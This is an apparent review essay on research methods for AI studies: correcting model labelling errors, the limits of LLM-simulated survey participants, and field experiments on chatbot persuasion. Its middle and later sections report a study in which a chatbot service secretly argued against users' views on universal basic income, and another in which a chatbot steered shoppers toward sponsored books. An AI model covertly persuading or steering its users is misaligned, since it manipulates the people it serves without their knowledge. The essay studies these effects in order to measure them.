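Researchers can correct for label errors, including those related to the outcome, by having people code a random subset of the texts. The corrected estimate is

effect with model labels, all texts + (effect with human labels, subset − effect with model labels, subset).

Suppose the model's labels give an estimated effect of 2.4 points over all 10,000 answers. In a random subset of 2,000, human labels give 3.1 points and the model's labels give 2.5. The model's labels understate the effect by 0.6 points in the subset, so the corrected estimate is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 points. The researcher can make this correction without knowing why the model makes mistakes.

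In the reanalyses that included the sign reversal, a correction of this type brought the estimates within about 0.02 of those from human labels. The confidence intervals were wider when people had coded fewer texts. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off, in which corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but the share of real differences that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase reflects uncertainty that the uncorrected analysis had ignored.

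The subset has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities. If the feature is rare, a simple random sample will contain few of the texts the model missed. Farahat therefore sampled more heavily where misses were likely and weighted the results accordingly.

The people coding the subset shouldn't know the outcomes either. When a reader in Farahat's study could see the salaries, the labels followed pay about three times as steeply as when the salaries were hidden, though the difference could be due to chance.

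*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts code 5% to 10% of the texts, but the number of texts coded matters more than the percentage. With only 200 loan answers, 5% is ten, and the researcher would do better to have people code all 200.

The correction assumes the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for texts that careful readers interpret differently. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 45% of answers are clearly confident and another 10% could be labeled either way, the share of confident answers is between 45% and 55%.

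### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

A simulation of participants can produce realistic answers and still get the effect of a text wrong. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 60 to 62. One simulation gives 70 without the message and 72 with it, so its averages are 10 points too high but its estimated effect is correct. Another gives 60 and 66, so its averages are closer to the real ones, but its estimated effect is 6 points, three times the true effect.

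Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants had received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention told them how many scientists agree that humans cause climate change, and another had them write a letter as their future selves. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how much of a task people completed to have trees planted.

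Li and Ji gave each real participant's profile and intervention to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and asked for that person's answers. They measured realism by the average distance between a person's simulated and actual answers, and accuracy by the distance between the simulated and actual treatment effects, both in points on a 100-point scale. They compared the models with two regressions trained on human data.

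| Method | Error in people's answers | Error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Models with profiles only | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Models also shown six similar people's answers | 22.8 to 25.0 | Larger than with profiles only in 8 of 9 cases |
| Models told to infer values and beliefs first | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

The models' answers were nearly as realistic as the regressions', but their errors in treatment effects were about twice as large. Showing the models real answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers would therefore usually have led a researcher to less accurate effect estimates.

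Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Noise in the human results may be part of the reason, because each intervention had only about 80 participants per country. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance would typically move a measured effect by about 4 points. This noise also accounts for some of the error in the table, but it can't explain why the regressions did so much better than the models on the same data.

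Li and Ji then rewrote three of the interventions in three ways: paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force, and reversing their message. GPT-4o-mini's estimates for belief and policy support generally followed the direction of the message. Reversing the message about scientific agreement reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points. The estimates for tree planting showed no consistent pattern. Removing the persuasive force of the same message raised the estimate by 3.5 points, and reversing the message lowered it by 1.3 points. No people read the rewritten versions, so the test can show whether the simulation responds sensibly to changes in a message but can't show whether its estimates are accurate.

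A partial explanation may be that the models predict what people do from what they believe. The correlation between belief and tree planting was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in the basic simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model to infer values first raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects.

The experiments were all about climate, and all three models were small and already dated, so newer models may well estimate effects better. Realistic answers still would not guarantee accurate effects, so researchers would need to test for both.

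### Confounding inside a simulation

Assigning a simulated participant to a condition can change who that participant was beforehand, because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Random assignment can't do this in an experiment with real people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, give the example of describing someone as 65 years old, which may lead the model to assume that the person is retired, less healthy or on a different income. A researcher who meant to change only age would then have changed several things at once.

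The treatment can have the same effect. Suppose 30% of people with savings and 60% of people without follow a chatbot's advice, however technical it sounds. A model that reads technical advice might assume an 80% chance that the user has savings, compared with 40% for plain advice. The simulated rates of following the advice are then

technical: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

plain: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%.

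Technical language seems to make people 12 percentage points less likely to follow advice, although its true effect is zero.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested for this by giving identical simulated users different treatments, such as a chatbot that praised a book or one that criticised it. They also asked the users about characteristics that a treatment can't change, such as race. If those answers differ between treatments, the model is simulating different people.

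The answers differed by amounts that varied widely between the six models. Most comparisons used 30 simulated conversations per treatment, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points for a characteristic that half of the users have.

The researchers then asked the simulated users for further details and added the same details to both versions of each user. Details closely related to the topic often made the two groups more alike, but general ones such as region and income sometimes made them less alike. The estimated effects changed at first and then levelled off. But without human results for the same treatments, we can't tell whether they levelled off at the right values.

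In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) propose telling the model how the experiment works. If the prompt includes the fact that the researcher set a price at random, the price is weaker evidence about anything else. In a comparison with a real experiment on 40 products, this improved the results of every model they tested. They also warn that adding details to the prompt can make the model give them too much weight.

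### The case for simulated participants

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from comparisons with large collections of human experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reviews these comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues had models predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 experiments in psychology and management. The best model reproduced the direction and significance of 81% of the main effects.

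Other researchers have simulated particular people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and used the interviews to predict their survey answers. The predictions matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

These impressive results make it hard to dismiss simulated participants as noise, but in both large collections the simulated effects were larger on average than the effects in people. In Cui and colleagues' study, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation. Statistical significance means little here anyway, since a researcher can keep adding simulated participants until even a tiny bias is significant.

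Accuracy also varies between models and tasks. Zhang and Ma had language models simulate people based on their earlier survey answers, then tested for 16 effects that had appeared in the real people's decisions. The best model reproduced 11 and the worst 5. In one task, an arbitrary number influenced people's guesses of how many countries Africa has, but three of the models gave the correct number, 54, at least nine times out of ten.

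*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated belief changes were statistically indistinguishable from human ones only when the models started with realistic opinions. A researcher would therefore need to survey people's opinions before simulating how a chatbot changes them.

### Validating a simulation as evidence about people

*This human study did not involve human subjects* distinguishes two ways to justify using simulated participants. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that a simulation matches people in one setting and then rely on it in a similar one. In statistical calibration, they also collect human data in the new study and use it to correct the simulation.

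The heuristic approach gives valid estimates only under two conditions. First, the model's training data must not include the experiments used to test it or those it will be used to predict. Otherwise the model may have memorized the results, and its accuracy on published experiments would be weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't rule out memorization.

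The second condition is that the simulation's errors don't distort the researcher's estimate. If simulated answers are 1 point too high with a treatment and 1 point too low without it, the average error is zero but the estimated effect is 2 points too large. The researcher can check this only if she already knows the effect in humans, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

Calibration avoids the second condition. One version calculates

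human estimate − λ × (simulated estimate for the same people − simulated estimate for a larger group),

where λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose an experiment with 400 people gives an effect of 3.0 points. The simulation gives 5.0 for those 400 people and 4.6 for 10,000 others from the same population. With λ = 0.5, the calibrated estimate is 3.0 − 0.5 × (5.0 − 4.6) = 2.8 points. The simulation exaggerates the effect in both groups, so its bias cancels out. It contributes only the information that these 400 people seem to be slightly more responsive than average.

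So far the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the resulting estimate was about as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. A simulation whose answers correlate at about 0.35 with people's real answers would produce a gain of that size. Asking people about their beliefs at baseline will often improve precision much more.

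### Choosing which texts to test

Simulation is most useful for deciding which texts to show to people. Suppose a researcher has 100 versions of a warning about loans and can test only ten. If the simulated effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, the ten best versions in the simulation will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations better than ten chosen at random. Even if the simulation exaggerates every effect, it can still guide this choice as long as it ranks the texts reasonably well.

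The correlation may be lower than 0.5 in practice. Hewitt and colleagues' figure of 0.85 comes from comparing very different experiments, and ranking 100 similar warnings is probably harder. The researcher can check by adding a few randomly chosen versions to the human test. If they do as well as the versions the simulation ranked highest, the simulation isn't helping. She should estimate the effects only from the human test data, which then serve the same purpose as the test set in a split sample.

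Researchers can also use simulated participants to find confusing questions or faults in a chatbot's instructions before anyone takes part. Simulated participants cannot replace people when the purpose is to measure the size of an effect, show that a chatbot is safe, or learn how an unfamiliar group would respond. For example, if a chatbot's advice doesn't lead simulated customers to borrow more, a bank still doesn't know what its real customers would do.

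## From measured attitudes to actions and everyday use

Experiments that measure opinions straight after a paid conversation don't show whether people act on their new opinions, or whether they would have raised the subject without being paid. For example, a chatbot might convince Amina that £4,000 would be enough, but she may still apply for £8,000, and she might never have raised the subject if nobody had paid her to have the conversation.

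### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

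| Outcome | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Sent charity money to the group behind the petition, not to an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Amount donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

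The clicking result depended heavily on the child poverty petition and was not statistically significant without it. The effects on signing are large, and the second experiment replicated the first with new participants. But signing a petition takes very little effort. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) makes a similar objection to the experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did. Participants in that experiment were giving away fractions of a pound.

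### Attitudes as a guide to actions

Attitudes were a poor stand-in for actions in these experiments, because a chatbot's effect on attitudes was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing. The first petition experiment had 15 persuasive conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

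Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on few conditions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18 across eight. So the data don't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

Chance errors in the estimated effects also pull the correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, the test for differences in signing between strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, whereas chance alone would give 7 on average. Chance therefore probably accounts for about a third of the variation between the strategies' estimated effects on signing.

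Still, the researchers had enough conditions to detect a very strong relationship. The effect on attitudes correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 with how much participants said they had learned, while the effect on signing correlated at −0.15 and −0.16. Some of this difference may arise because the same people rated both their learning and their attitudes in the same survey, whereas signing was not a rating.

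The comparison between instructions is stronger evidence because it uses thousands of people instead of a handful of averages. In the first experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points).

In the second experiment, the information strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest effect of any strategy, although it has the largest effect on attitudes. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and an instruction that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A regulator who limited claim density because of the Levers results might therefore do little to reduce an AI's influence on actions.

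An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on attitudes and actions differed. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who had. A strong supporter has little room to become more supportive but may not have signed yet. If she were then persuaded to sign, a study that measured only attitudes would record no effect on her.

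None of this shows that a person whose attitude changed was no more likely to sign, because the correlations compare conditions and not people.

Advice can also change what people do without changing much of what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to receive information about past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI, both, or neither. Most people asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their uncertainty or understanding of economics.

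Attitudes can also differ when behavior does not. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the AI advisers shared more facts than the human ones, and participants found the AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy, but donations did not differ.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service with features such as web search and voice, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 still-active users to one of three groups.

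| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the person's view of universal basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the person's view of universal basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular payment that everyone receives without conditions. The covert assistant had instructions to add a sentence or two about it, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs or taxes. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

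People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service for all three groups, and by the end 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. Some mentions did not argue for the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who saw at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points.

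The final survey included a conversation, and participants answered questions about basic income before and after it. The covert estimate uses the answers from before that conversation and compares the covert group with both other groups, because those two groups had used the same ordinary assistant.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
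| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Dropout after assignment probably explains little of this, because 81% of each group completed the final survey. The covert effect is significant on the preregistered one-sided test, which is sensitive only to movement in the intended direction, but would be at the 5% threshold on a two-sided test. There is therefore only weak evidence that covert persuasion had any effect, but strong evidence that its effect was much smaller than the overt conversation's, since even the top of its interval is only about a fifth of the overt effect of 0.36.

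Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among people who heard the argument because of their assignment, assuming that the other mentions of basic income had no effect. The covert arguments were also weaker. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in a typical overt one.

Timing also confounds the comparison, because the survey measured the overt effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. The covert effect was 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. People weren't randomly assigned to have openings, so this only suggests that the effect fades. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have shown how long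 each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small.

They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. They argue that a company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise political subjects more often or argue harder, and that users would notice and leave.

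The experiment supports the first half of that prediction better than the second. People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). But they sent about as many messages as the others, so the commercial penalty appeared only in their stated intentions.

### How many people a small effect requires

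Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of two equal groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

people. Here d is the effect in standard deviations and r is the correlation between people's baseline and final answers. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 makes this happen 80% of the time.

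| Correlation with baseline, r | People per group to detect 0.034 | People per group to detect 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 13,600 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 10,200 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 6,900 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 4,900 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 23 |

An experiment with a few hundred people could easily detect the overt effect but would almost always miss the covert one, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people.

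Averaging several baseline measures helps more than using one, because chance fluctuations in people's answers partly cancel out. If any two of a person's answers correlate at 0.7, the average of six baseline answers correlates at about 0.81 with the final one. This would reduce the required sample from 6,900 to about 4,700 per group.

Velez and colleagues adjusted for six measures of people's views on basic income, all taken before the treatment. This gave a standard error of 0.018, compared with about 0.04 for groups of that size without adjustment. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034, their one-sided test had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. Significant estimates from experiments with limited power tend to be too large, because underestimates are less likely to reach significance.

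Low exposure also increases the required sample size, for the same reason. If an argument reaches only half of the people assigned to hear it, the average effect halves and the required sample quadruples. Researchers could reduce the required sample by randomising each person only when their conversation first offers an opening for the argument, but the estimate would then apply only to people whose conversations offer one.

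Measuring effects on actions usually requires even larger samples than measuring effects on attitudes. An experiment without baseline measures needs about 39,000 people per group to detect a 1-percentage-point change in a vote that would otherwise split evenly.

### Other topics, longer exposure and many users

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected the topic to come up often and people's views on it to be easy to change. On their platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Covert persuasion on most other political issues would therefore probably have even less effect.

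The result carries over less easily to subjects on which people ask for advice. If Amina asks which loan to take, the chatbot can promote one without changing the subject, because she has asked for a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot was also responding to requests for recommendations when it steered shoppers towards sponsored books, and few of them noticed any bias. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations in the field experiment. A company that wanted to sell loans could reach many users through such recommendations.

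Another objection is that eight weeks is too short a test, because people may use the same assistant for years. Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade, and a pilot on the same platform gives some evidence about that. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that argued either that it is good for mental health or that the evidence is mixed. The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

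If half of any effect fades each month and the chatbot adds the same amount every month, an effect of 0.034 after two months means the chatbot adds about 0.023 a month. The total would then level off at about 0.045, however long the campaign continued. If nothing faded, the total would reach about 0.4 after two years, more than the effect of the overt conversation. The weekly surveys showed no sign of growth, but they were too imprecise to distinguish these two cases.

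Effects don't always fade at the same rate. Linch points out that the reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 was still present two months later, whereas most of the effect on policy attitudes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had gone after five to ten months. Corrections to factual beliefs may last longer than shifts in policy opinion, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

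Even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that it could decide a close election. If ten million voters used a covertly persuasive chatbot, a 1-point effect would change 100,000 votes. But the interval around that 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the chatbot would change no votes or several hundred thousand.

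The assistant in the experiment also argued against each person's existing view. A company promoting one policy would make many of its arguments to people who already agreed, so it would probably gain fewer votes per user.

### Who chooses to have the conversation

Voters can ignore a chatbot that study participants are paid to talk to. Simon (2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI's advantage is therefore much smaller than one would expect from the low price of generating text.

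Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted with chatbots in the 2026 US midterms replied. At that rate, a campaign that contacted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. Even if those conversations had the same 21-point effect as the overt one about basic income, the campaign would change about 360 people's positions, or 0.36% of those it contacted.

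Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion must have been weak because Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertising, and a 1-point effect would be impossible to detect among everything else that moves an election.

People who start political conversations with a chatbot may also respond differently from people researchers pay to do so. Velez and colleagues expect the unpaid group to be more interested in politics and harder to persuade. To estimate the effect on that group, researchers could ask all participants before random assignment whether they would have the conversation without payment, then report the effect separately for those who say yes. Observing whether participants return to the topic unpaid would be better,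 because stated willingness is only an attitude.

### What users know about the chatbot

A conversation can affect users differently if they know more about its purpose. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A chatbot argued against participants' views on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of fifteen political questions in the second. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively.

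Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable extra benefit. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warnings don't seem to have worked by making people distrust AI in general.

The warning clearly helped, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points. That is a reduction of about a quarter instead of a half, probably because the averages weight the two experiments and their topics differently. There was also no group without a persuasive chatbot, so some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People with extreme first answers often give more moderate second ones, which here would look like movement towards the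 chatbot's side.

People's beliefs about who they are talking to also affect how they respond. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine.

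Estimates may therefore go out of date as the public learns about chatbots, even if the chatbots stay the same. The field experiment's consent form mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information. If that made them warier, covert persuasion could have a larger effect on users who have no reason to suspect it.

### Changes in models and in what people write

Chatbots also change. Linch notes that published experiments lag behind the newest models, and a newer model isn't always more persuasive in the way a researcher expects. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same instruction raised belief with some companies' models and lowered it with another's, so the effect estimated for one model could have the opposite sign for its replacement.

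The effect of an instruction also depends on what users write. Velez and colleagues tested their covert instructions on opening messages from participants' earlier conversations, and the assistant mentioned basic income in 30% of replies when instructed to argue for it and 23% when instructed to argue against it. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see at least one mention, but in the experiment the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. One likely reason is that the test messages came from a period when the researchers were paying participants to do tasks such as looking up economic data, and those tasks gave the assistant more opportunities to bring up basic income than people's own questions did.
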